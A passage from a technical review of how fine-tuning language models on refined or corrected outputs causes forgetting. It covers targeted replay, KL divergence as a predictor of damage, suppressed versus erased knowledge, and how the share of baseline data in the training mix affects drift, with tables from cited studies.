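| Random | 5.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Often forgotten in the past | 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Forecast to break (vector method) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Known to break | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Replay didn't reduce the share of successful corrections. Choosing which examples to replay clearly helped BART0 and the larger FLAN-T5, but on the smaller FLAN-T5, the list of often forgotten examples did nearly as well as the forecast. Replaying more random examples also helps. Jin and Ren estimate that it would take two to five times as many random examples to match targeted replay, although their figures for the smaller FLAN-T5 imply less than twice as many.

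The forecasts also become outdated as the model changes. The vector method's F1 fell from 40.0 after 10 fixes to 12.4 after 200, or to 23.4 if it kept its earlier predictions on the list. A team that updates its model repeatedly would have to retrain the forecaster.

In a follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), Jin and Ren measured how much learning each of many new tasks damaged a model's performance on each of many old examples. A few patterns accounted for most of the resulting table, so they could predict the damage from an unseen task by filling in the missing entries, as a recommendation system predicts a viewer's film ratings from those of other viewers. They reduced forgetting by giving more weight in replay to the examples with the highest predicted damage.

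The first study trains models on corrections of their own errors, which is unusually close to training on refined outputs. But its models are small by current standards, and its answers are mostly a few words long and scored only on whether they match the reference. This scoring can miss gradual changes in long answers.

### From single answers to whole updates

The kernel relation is impractical for predicting the total damage from a large update. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for one number that could do so. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks for general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Across dozens of runs with SFT and with reinforcement learning, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the original model, measured on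 queries from the new task:

D = average over new-task queries x of KL(π0(· | x) ‖ πθ(· | x))

This is surprising, because the training is supposed to change the model's behavior on new-task queries. It is also convenient, because a team can compute D without knowing which old skills are at risk.

The strongest evidence comes from a toy task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to name a digit of the same parity as the one in a picture. For a picture of a 4, any even digit was correct. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve fitted to D accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and runs with SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. KL divergence in the opposite direction gave an R² of 0.93, while the size of the change in weights gave at most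 0.58 and the size of the change in internal activations at most 0.55. For the language models, the fit to D was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that, in the toy task, individual training steps that caused a larger KL change on the digits tended to point more in the direction that raised the error on clothing. We would expect this from the kernel account if the two tasks share weights, but it is only a correlation. They say they have no mechanism to explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

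The toy task allowed a direct test. For each picture, SFT labels were drawn from the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's predictions. A network trained on these labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, which forgot less than networks trained with SFT on arbitrary correct labels. If the result generalises, the damage from SFT depends largely on which correct answers it uses as targets.

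### Choosing between correct refinements

The ideal dataset has a simple form. Suppose S is the set of correct answers to a query, and π0(S | x) is the probability that the deployed model gives one of them. Among all distributions q that contain only correct answers, the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ π0) is

q\*(y | x) = π0(y | x) / π0(S | x) for y in S, and zero otherwise

This distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities among the correct answers and removes the wrong ones. Sampling from π0 and discarding wrong answers produces exactly this distribution. Its distance from π0 is −log π0(S | x), the smallest shift that can make the model always right on query x.

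That minimum is 0.69 nats for a query the model gets right half the time, and 4.6 nats for one it gets right once in a hundred attempts. Refined outputs come from queries the model handled badly, so even the best possible refinements may require a large shift.

The choice of refinement can make the shift much larger than necessary. Suppose ten answers are correct and the model gives each of them 5% of the time. Moving all the probability to one of them shifts the distribution by 3.0 nats, compared with 0.69 for spreading it evenly across all ten. ILF's selection step favours concentrating on one answer, because it keeps only the best refinement.

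Among equally correct refinements, a team should therefore prefer the one to which π0 already assigns the highest probability. It should calculate that probability from the query alone, because including the feedback makes the refinement look more likely than it will be in use. Averaging over tokens avoids favouring short answers. When several refinements are good, keeping more than one stays closer to q\* than keeping only the most likely one. But the team shouldn't set a strict probability cut-off, which, like a perplexity filter, could discard needed corrections.

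### Where the KL relation fails

The ideal dataset beat reinforcement learning only in the toy task, and a similar experiment with language models had much worse results. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each training query from the original model, kept the correct ones, which are in principle samples from q\*, and fine-tuned on them. They compared this with SFT on correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and with reinforcement learning. The training tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). Each cell below gives the average number of points lost on other tasks, with the KL divergence from the original model on the new task in brackets.

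| Model and training task | SFT on own correct answers | SFT on larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
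| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

Reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. Across all the results, divergence and forgetting had a correlation of 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Pooling the results is a harsh test of the prediction, because the divergences on Countdown are on a completely different scale from the others. The reversals within rows are stronger evidence against it, and they concern the choice a team makes when selecting refined outputs for SFT.

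Training on the model's own answers lowered scores by an average of 17 points over the six rows, compared with 21 for the larger model's answers. So familiar wording probably helps somewhat, but it doesn't make SFT safe. Training on unguided answers did little harm in Kim and colleagues' experiments, but they tested their models only on mathematics, the subject they had trained them on. One possible reason theory and practice differ is that q\* describes a whole distribution, while SFT trains on a few samples from it and can keep raising their probability well past the target.

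Chen and colleagues found that fresh samples made a large difference. When they generated new answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the training queries, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. They explain this advantage with a simplified model that treats old and new behaviour as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) develops this approach mathematically.

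The relation between divergence and forgetting also held only partly in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026). On one of its two datasets, larger divergence went with more forgetting in both models tested. On the other, a set of biomedical questions, larger divergence went with less forgetting of instruction following. Each correlation rests on only six training runs, so this is weak evidence against the relation, but it shows that the relation isn't reliable enough to predict the result of a few runs.

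A divergence measured on the new task can only be an indirect guide to what happens elsewhere. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound that uses the old task instead:

change in average reward on the old task ≤ B √(H · D_old / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D_old is the average KL divergence per token on old-task queries. Penalizing divergence on the new task protects the old task only if their queries are similar enough. Even the direct bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 500 tokens and a divergence of 0.001 per token, it guarantees only that average reward changes by no more than 0.5.

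Corrected and untouched queries may come from the same users, which would make the divergence measured on the new task more informative than it is when a model learns a new subject. But the corrected queries were selected because the model answered them poorly, so a team that has logs of ordinary traffic should measure the divergence there as well.

### Erased or only suppressed?

A model that stops giving a right answer may have lost the knowledge behind it, or may have stopped using it. To distinguish the two, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on instructions for up to ten epochs, or passes through the data. They then briefly trained each version on web text similar to its original training data, choosing passages the original model already predicted well so that this step would add little new knowledge. They called the loss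 pseudo forgetting if the model's score on knowledge tests recovered, and actual forgetting if it didn't.

Early losses were pseudo forgetting. Actual forgetting began after about four epochs in the 7-billion-parameter model and two in the 13-billion one. The tests were multiple choice. Early in training, the restored models did slightly better than the original, so the restoring step itself affected the scores and could have hidden a small real loss.

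*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order of events in models whose training the researchers controlled completely. They trained a small model on text generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on text that used only some of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped using the missing rules in its output, but it could still interpret them in its input. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

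The same happened to a model trained on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about 100. If French was reintroduced before that point, the model recovered it immediately, but after that point it relearned French much more slowly. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models showed this gap between output and internal representations only in some cases.

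Luo and colleagues argue that the two stages have different causes. The new data consistently shift the model in one direction, which suppresses the old behaviour, while random variation between training batches slowly degrades the representations. As evidence, they report that the time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time to representational loss was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. When they altered the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of words that were already unlikely, the slow deterioration continued at the same pace. Penalising distance from the original weights delayed or prevented this deterioration without affecting the initial suppression.

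*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) connects suppression to the kernel account. In its simplified model of memory, each new fact shifts the internal state of an old one in proportion to the overlap between their subjects. The fact-specific parts of these shifts mostly cancel, while the common part moves the states of all the old facts in the same direction. This common shift makes the kind of answer found in the new data more likely, so the model stops giving the old answers even though the differences between the old facts remain. The smaller, fact-specific changes accumulate more slowly, but they do erase knowledge.

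Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew, which collapsed. They then removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model forget some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones.

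When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of some old facts recovered as training continued, even without the edit, then slowly declined. Recall never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product helps predict the type of manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping the model and training doesn't undo it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

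Refined outputs probably resemble the product facts more than the invented people. They share a refiner, a style and often a kind of fault, so a single shift across all of them would keep reducing the training loss. If so, further training on refined outputs alone is unlikely to restore suppressed answers. A user whose query has a suppressed answer that was never refined still gets the wrong answer, even if the model retains the knowledge.

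## How does the share of baseline data affect drift and forgetting?

In published work that mixes baseline data with refined outputs, the baseline share ranges from 1% to 80% of the training mixture, partly because the same share affects different queries differently. Baseline data can bring back errors on queries that a team corrected, but its exact share hardly changes the best answer to queries that the team left alone.

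### Old and new behaviour as two modes

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan work out what the share does in Chen and colleagues' simplified model, which has one peak, or mode, for old behaviour and one for new. Call the two distributions over outputs p_old and p_new. The trained model mixes its own versions of them:

q(y) = β q_old(y) + (1 − β) q_new(y)

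Here β is the model's weight on old behaviour. The model can forget in two ways. In mass forgetting, β falls to zero and the model stops producing the old behaviour, even if q_old still matches p_old exactly. In old-component drift, β stays above zero but q_old moves away from p_old. For example, suppose a support assistant used to answer refund questions with a numbered list of steps. After mass forgetting, it would no longer write lists, while after drift it would still write them but leave out steps.

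Suppose that old and new outputs never overlap, and that q_old and q_new are already correct. If the training data contain only new outputs, the SFT loss is, apart from a constant,

KL(p_new ‖ q) = log 1/(1 − β)

This is 2.3 when β is 0.9, 0.69 when β is 0.5, and zero only when β is zero. Any probability given to old outputs is taken from the new ones, so the optimum is β = 0. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove the same optimum for overlapping outputs, as long as the two distributions differ. But when there is no overlap, the loss does nothing to change q_old itself. The model keeps the old behaviour intact but never uses it, much like the early stage of suppression that Luo and colleagues observed. A real network stores both behaviours in the same weights, so the old behaviour can also drift.

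The weight β approaches zero slowly. In their analysis, training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds of β, so β falls at a rate of β²(1 − β) when the outputs don't overlap. Falling from 10% to 1% then takes about nine times as long as falling from 50% to 10%. A short training run can therefore leave some old behaviour in place even though none would remain at the optimum.

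Now suppose that old outputs make up a fraction λ of the training data. The loss becomes

λ log(λ/β) + (1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/(1 − β))

which is zero when β = λ and positive otherwise. The model ends up with exactly as much old behaviour as its training data contain. This works only if the old outputs are in the training data. If a team instead lets the old model produce a fraction λ of the answers, and trains the combined system on new outputs alone, the new model's own β still goes to zero.

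In the two-mode model, keeping 95% of the old behaviour takes 95% baseline data. That figure may not apply to a language model, because the two-mode model has no queries. A language model has a separate distribution of answers for each query, and a team mostly wants to keep the answers to some queries and change the answers to others.

### Corrected queries and untouched queries

The same argument applies to each query separately. Let b(x) be the fraction of baseline examples that have query x, and r(x) the fraction of refined examples that do. The terms of the loss that involve x are

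−λ b(x) E_base[log π(y | x)] − (1 − λ) r(x) E_ref[log π(y | x)]

where the averages run over the answers to x in each dataset. A sufficiently flexible model minimises this sum by mixing the two sets of answers in proportion to their weights:

π\*(y | x) = w(x) p_base(y | x) + (1 − w(x)) p_ref(y | x)

w(x) = λ b(x) / [λ b(x) + (1 − λ) r(x)]

Suppose π0 answers a query wrongly 80% of the time and the refined answer is right. Suppose also that the baseline answers are samples from π0 and the query is equally common in both datasets, so w(x) = λ. At λ = 0.3, the model that fits the data best is wrong on this query 0.3 × 80% = 24% of the time, and at λ = 0.5 it is wrong 40% of the time. Without baseline data it would never be wrong, so adding baseline data restores part of the error that the team set out to remove.

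The weight w(x) can also be far from λ. In a mixture of 7,000 refined outputs and 3,000 baseline examples from ordinary traffic, λ is 0.3. A query that makes up 1% of the traffic appears about 30 times in the baseline data. If the team refined it only 7 times, 30 of its 37 examples are baseline, so w(x) is 81% and the best-fitting model still gets the query wrong 65% of the time. To prevent this, the team can remove corrected queries and their close paraphrases from the baseline data.

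For a query that appears only in the baseline data, r(x) = 0 and w(x) = 1 whatever the value of λ, so the best answer distribution is the one in the baseline data. This optimum is the same whether the baseline share is 1% or 50%. With no baseline data, the loss doesn't constrain the answer. In theory, then, adding a little baseline data matters for these queries, but increasing its share further doesn't.

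In practice, the share does matter for these queries, because training stops before the model reaches the optimum and the refined outputs interfere in the meantime. A small calculation in the spirit of the kernel relation shows how. Suppose that a step on refined outputs lowers an untouched answer's lead over its nearest rival by 0.01 on average. Suppose also that a step on similar baseline queries restores 5% of whatever lead the answer has lost. After 300 steps, the lead has shrunk by these amounts:

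| Baseline share | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead lost | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An answer that started with a lead of 1 would flip with 10% baseline data but not with 30%, although training has the same optimum in both cases. The rates are invented, but in any such calculation a smaller share needs more steps to take effect. Once the model fits the refined outputs well, they stop changing it, and even 1% baseline data would slowly restore the lead.

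Limited capacity has a more lasting effect. If the network can't represent both sets of answers, λ determines which set it fits better. In the extreme case where it can't distinguish a corrected query from an untouched one, it treats them as a single query and mixes their answers according to w.

Most queries that users will send appear in neither the refined data nor the baseline data. Baseline data protects the answers to those queries only through weights that the model also uses to answer similar baseline queries, so the range of queries it covers matters as well as its share of the training mix.

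### When 1% is enough

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of mixing very small shares of pretraining data into fine-tuning. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on RedPajama V2, a large collection of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text from the Pile, another collection, including scientific papers, code, court opinions and mathematics exercises. The fine-tuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and pretraining data made up 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5% of the mixture. Trying every combination took 1,500 runs. From each run they kept the version that best predicted unseen text of the new kind, and they measured forgetting as the rise in that version's loss on pretraining text.

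One formula fitted the results well in every domain:

L_after = L_before + A · Dᵇ / ((1 + Bλ) N)ᵃ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and the constants depend on the domain. Forgetting increases with D, because the model trains for longer before it starts to overfit, and decreases with model size. In this formula, adding a share λ of pretraining data has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bλ times larger. For mathematics, B is 9,135, so adding a 1% share is equivalent to making the model about 92 times larger. For Wikipedia, B is 287, so adding the same share is equivalent to making it about four times larger.

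The next table shows the rise in pretraining loss that the fitted constants predict for the smallest model after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens. The figures exclude E, which adds another 0.05 or 0.06.

| New text | No pretraining data | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

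Bethune and colleagues' formula predicts that a 1% share of pretraining data reduces forgetting, although they conclude that 1% is enough to prevent it. That share cuts the part of the rise in loss that depends on λ by a factor of about 28 for mathematics, but only by a factor of 2 for Wikipedia, where there was little forgetting to begin with. The predicted rise also depends on model size. For the largest model, it is only 0.05 on scientific papers, even without any pretraining data.

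No share of baseline data removes E. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to their constant fine-tuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the benefit of lowering it. Further training on pretraining data alone would have the same effect. A team that sees a small drop in performance at every value of λ should therefore check its learning rate before adding more baseline data.

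The formula's average error is 0.49% of the total loss, most of which the model had before fine-tuning. If the loss were 3, the error would be about 0.015, a quarter of the rise that remains for mathematics with 1% baseline data. The formula is therefore more reliable for telling large effects from small ones than for choosing between 1% and 2%. It extrapolated well to the two larger models, predicting their loss to within 0.83% using constants fitted on models of up to 334 million parameters.

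A 1% share can be very little text. In one typical run, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens when it reached its best point. When the researchers limited the supply of pretraining text, a small amount was enough for short runs. In longer runs, the model saw the same passages so often that it overfitted to them, and forgetting increased.

The added text barely hurt performance on the new domain and sometimes improved it. With 900,000 tokens of company emails as the new data, the loss on unseen emails first fell and then rose as the share of added text grew.

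These results all come from small models that continue raw text, and their original pretraining data was available. A chat model can predict web text well and still stop following instructions, so the 1% figure doesn't directly apply to fine-tuning on refined outputs.

### When teams needed more

In *Neutral Residues*, Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2025) got better results with larger shares of baseline data when they taught French to an English model with 1 billion parameters. They assumed that a team wouldn't have the original training data, so they used English Wikipedia instead. They measured the model's loss on medical research text to test whether it kept its English more generally. In the first experiment, they trained only adapters, which are small blocks added alongside the original weights.

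| English share | English loss | French loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.663 | 1.175 |
| 0 | 0.720 | 0.810 |
| 1% | 0.707 | 0.810 |
| 10% | 0.687 | 0.812 |
| 50% | 0.683 | 0.828 |

Signe Talla and colleagues call these scores perplexity, but perplexity can't be below 1, so the scores are presumably some form of loss. A 1% share of baseline data prevented 23% of the damage to English, a 10% share 58%, and a 50% share 65%. Raising the share from 10% to 50% added little protection and slowed the learning of French, so the researchers used 10% from then on.

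The effect of adding 10% English data depended on the training method. Updating all of the weights raised English loss to 0.874 without English data and to 0.811 with it, so the English data prevented only 30% of the increase.

A shortage of baseline tokens doesn't explain why 1% did so little here. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a 1% share came to about 260 million tokens, more than 400 times the 600,000 that were enough in Bethune and colleagues' example. Longer training, a new language and substitute data could all have contributed.

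Two older dialogue studies used baseline shares of about half or more. In one, *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and Cho (2019) pretrained a model on news and fine-tuned it on conversations. Their method, mix-review, adds news, the baseline data, to the conversations and reduces the amount after each pass. They tried starting ratios of news to conversation from 1 to 16 and found that 4 usually worked well. With a starting ratio of 4 and a 30% reduction after each pass, the baseline share is 80% in the first pass and 49% in the fifth.

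To test how much knowledge the model retained, He and colleagues asked it about trending topics from 2016 and measured the word overlap between its replies and reference descriptions. On one set of conversations, the score was 0.347 before fine-tuning, 0.162 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.261 with mix-review. Perplexity on new conversations also improved slightly, from 11.54 to 11.07. But the researchers chose the mixing ratio by its effect on conversation, so it may not be the best for retaining knowledge.

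*Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues, 2022) used data much closer to refined outputs. Its model ranked ready-made replies for Amazon's customer-service staff, who could accept the model's suggestion or search for a better one. The team then fine-tuned the model on those choices. With this data alone, the model got better at ranking the ready-made replies but steadily worse on general customer conversations. Adding an equal number of examples from the original training set improved performance on both. When customers were starting a return, staff accepted the top suggestion 71% of the time with the original model and 84.9% of the time after fine-tuning. The team tried no other ratio, so a 10% share of original data might have worked as well.

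### Sweeps on instruction-tuned models

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) ran the sweep closest to a chat-model update. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, on 9,600 questions and answers about facts from technical documents. Each training step used 32 of these question-answer pairs and 32 of the original model's answers to general instructions. They kept that ratio fixed and varied the weight of the baseline part of the loss, which penalised KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The weights 0, 0.25, 1 and 4 correspond to λ = 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In the table, "gain" is the rise in the percentage of questions about the new facts answered correctly, and "forgetting" is the average drop on five general benchmarks, in points.

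| λ, by loss weight | SmolLM3 gain | SmolLM3 forgetting | Qwen3 gain | Qwen3 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 25.1 | 8.8 | 20.3 |
| 0.2 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Most of the protection was already present at λ = 0.2. At higher values, forgetting changed by about a point in no consistent direction. Differences that small are hard to distinguish from noise, since the gap between gain and forgetting had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 points when Shi and colleagues repeated their main training runs. No setting between 0 and 0.2 was tested, so a much smaller share might have been enough.

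Forgetting at λ = 0 was severe partly because the new answers were short, averaging about 30 tokens compared with about 340 for the models' usual answers. Across the study's models and subjects, the typical reply on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20 after ordinary fine-tuning. Refined outputs of normal length would probably do less damage and might need less baseline data.

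Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that baseline data can also help a model learn the new task. They trained 150-million-parameter models on web text, then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions, and varied the amount of web text in the second stage. Including some web text lowered the loss on all three kinds of target data. Without it, a model would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to do equally well. The web text excluded code, and the best share of web text was smaller for code than for mathematics or instructions.

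The benefit also appeared when Kotha and Liang trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites. Its accuracy was 32.9% without baseline data, and adding general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%. They suggest that baseline data keeps the model from overfitting a small dataset and reduces the disruption at the start of fine-tuning. Sets of refined outputs are often small too, so a team that mixes in a moderate share of baseline data may lose few of its corrections, or none.

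Forgetting depends on how the baseline data is used as well as on its share. In an experiment from *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Mixing in another model's pretraining data as ordinary training data caused more forgetting than training on Verilog alone. When they instead used the same data to penalise KL divergence from the original model, forgetting almost disappeared. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports good results from combining open web data with a KL penalty.

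None of these sweeps uses refined outputs as the new data. Anthropic's Constitutional AI mixed its revised answers with about 27% baseline samples. Meta tuned the ratio for its character chatbots but didn't disclose it. Neither published results for other shares.

### Why the reported ratios don't transfer

The most successful or chosen shares from these studies have little in common, even in what they count.

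| Study | Baseline share | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 1% | Training text |
| Signe Talla and colleagues | 10% | Training text |
| Poddar and colleagues | 50% | Examples |
| He and colleagues | 80%, then less in each pass | Utterances |
| Shi and colleagues | 50% | Examples |
| | about 91% | Tokens |
| | 20% | Loss weight |

The last three rows describe a single recipe. Half of its examples are baseline data, but these are about ten times as long as the new ones, so they contain 91% of the tokens. Shi and colleagues average the loss within each example before combining the two parts, so length doesn't affect the weight. They multiply the baseline loss by 0.25, which gives it a fifth of the total weight. A team that copied the one-to-one ratio into software that averages over tokens would train at λ = 0.91.

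With token averaging, the effective share is

λ = n_b ℓ_b / (n_b ℓ_b + n_r ℓ_r)

where n_b and n_r are the numbers of baseline and refined examples, and ℓ_b and ℓ_r their average lengths. For 3,000 baseline answers of 300 tokens and 7,000 refined answers of 600, it is 0.18 rather than 0.3.

The share of baseline data is also ambiguous when a team trains for several passes. Suppose a team makes five passes over 1,000 refined outputs and draws 1,000 new baseline examples for each pass. Baseline data makes up 50% of the examples at every step, but five-sixths of the distinct examples overall. If the team repeated the same 1,000 baseline examples instead, the share at each step would be unchanged, but the model could start to memorise them, as Bethune and colleagues' models did in long runs.

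A percentage also doesn't show how many baseline examples the mixture contains. At 1%, a mixture of 10,000 examples has 100 baseline examples, too few to cover the range of things people ask a general assistant, while a mixture of 10 million has 100,000, which might be enough to cover it.

The researchers also chose their ratios for different purposes. Signe Talla and colleagues looked for a compromise between two languages, while He and colleagues wanted the best conversation model. Bethune and colleagues stopped each run at its best point on the new data, whereas Shi and colleagues always trained for 300 steps. Even with the same model and data, these choices could lead to different ratios.

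The best share may also change during training. In *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026) trained a controller on a small model to adjust the mixture as training went on, then used it for LLaMA-3-8B. Across five sequences of tasks, final forgetting was 3.5 points lower than with the best competing method that didn't have to learn its policy on the large model. The old behaviour at risk keeps changing when a model learns several tasks in succession, as it did here, so the advantage over a well-chosen fixed share may be smaller for a single update.

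### How to choose a share

A team therefore has to run its own sweep of baseline shares. Before starting, it should remove the corrected queries from the baseline data and set aside two groups of test queries. One contains new queries that lead to the same kind of fault as the corrected ones. The other is a random sample of ordinary traffic, on which the team can measure both drift and lost answers.

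The team should make the same number of passes over the refined outputs at every share. If it fixed the total number of examples instead, raising λ would also reduce training on the refined outputs, and the team couldn't tell which change had caused a result. With R refined outputs, the full mix contains R/(1 − λ) examples. For 7,000 refined outputs, the team would add about 70 baseline examples at λ = 0.01, 780 at 0.1, 3,000 at 0.3, 7,000 at 0.5 and 28,000 at 0.8. As Kotha and Liang note, training takes 1/(1 − λ) times as many steps as training on the refined outputs alone, which is twice as many at 0.5 and five times as many at 0.8.

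Because the runs differ in length, they also differ in how long the learning rate stays high. By saving several versions of the model from each run, the team can compare shares using versions that fix the same proportion of errors. The tested shares should be closer together at the low end, where the effect of baseline data changes fastest. Repeating the most promising settings with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between them is noise.

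Experiments on a smaller model can narrow the range of baseline shares to test. Kotha and Liang found that replay gave similar benefits at different model sizes, and Shihab and colleagues report that tasks keep roughly the same order of vulnerability as models grow. The best share may still differ between sizes, so the team still needs a few runs on the real model.

The team can then plot the gain on queries of the corrected type against the loss on ordinary traffic for each share, and discard any share that does worse on both than another. In Shi and colleagues' results for Qwen3, this rules out λ = 0, which had a smaller gain than λ = 0.2 and almost 19 points more forgetting. The slope between the remaining points shows how much gain the team would give up to reduce forgetting further. For Qwen3, moving from 0.2 to 0.8 would reduce the gain by 2.5 points and prevent only 0.2 points of forgetting.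 In the French experiment, moving from 1% to 10% lowered English loss by 0.020 and raised French loss by 0.002, while moving from 10% to 50% lowered English loss by only 0.004 and raised French loss by 0.016.

How much regression to accept in exchange for a fix depends on how common each kind of query is. Suppose the fault affects a type of query that makes up 2% of traffic, and a sweep over the share of baseline data gives the following invented results. The last column is 0.02 times the percentage fixed minus 0.98 times the percentage lost.

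| λ | Corrected-type queries fixed | Other answers lost, net | Change in correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 2.0% | −0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.8% | +0.4 |
| 0.3 | 55% | 0.3% | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.25% | +0.7 |

The update that fixes the most errors makes the product worse. The best share of baseline data is 0.3, although 0.5 is too close to rule out. If some errors matter more than others, the team should weight them by importance. The sample of ordinary traffic also has to be large. With 1,000 queries, a loss rate of 0.5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish most of these rows.

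The shape of the curve can reveal problems with the baseline data. If the fixes shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − λ, the baseline data probably still contains corrected queries, or paraphrases of them, with their old answers. If the loss on ordinary traffic hardly falls as λ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the baseline examples probably don't resemble the queries that are getting worse, and changing the examples is more likely to help than raising λ.

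## Which baseline data protects old behaviour best?

For a chat model, the evidence best supports using the model's own fresh answers to prompts like those its users send as baseline data. Original training data can work as well if a team has it. Similar public data is riskier, because ordinary training on it makes the model answer more like whoever wrote it.

### Two ways to use the same text

At each position in a baseline answer, a KL penalty compares the model's probabilities for every possible next word with π0's. If π0 wrote the answers, ordinary training on them also pushes the model towards π0's probabilities.

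To see why, let p_v be the probability that π0 gives to word v at some position, and q_v the probability that the updated model gives it. The KL penalty at that position is

Σ p_v log(p_v / q_v) = constant − Σ p_v log q_v

Ordinary training sees only one word, Z, which π0 drew from p, and its loss is −log q_Z. Averaged over many draws, this is −Σ p_v log q_v, the same expression without the constant. The gradients with respect to the word scores therefore also agree on average:

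KL penalty: q − p

Ordinary loss: q − e_Z

Here e_Z has a one for the sampled word and zeros elsewhere, so its average is p.

The ordinary loss is noisier than the KL loss. Before the update begins, q equals p, so the KL gradient is zero, but the gradient from a sampled word is not. Shi and colleagues show that the average squared length of the sampled gradient is 1 − Σ p_v². If π0 gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, this is 0.5, and each sample pushes the model towards one of them although nothing needs to change. If π0 gives one word a probability of 0.99, it is only about 0.02. These pushes cancel over many samples, but a small batch has too few for them to cancel fully.

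The two methods agree only if the team samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If π0 gives one word a probability of 70% and its only alternative 30%, sampling at temperature 0.7 produces the first word 77% of the time, so ordinary training would make the model more predictable. If someone else wrote the text, the average of e_Z is that writer's distribution, so ordinary training pulls the model towards the writer, while the KL penalty still pulls it towards π0.

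### The Verilog experiment

Marek, Cho and colleagues tested this difference in the Verilog experiment from *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 pairs of descriptions and code. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

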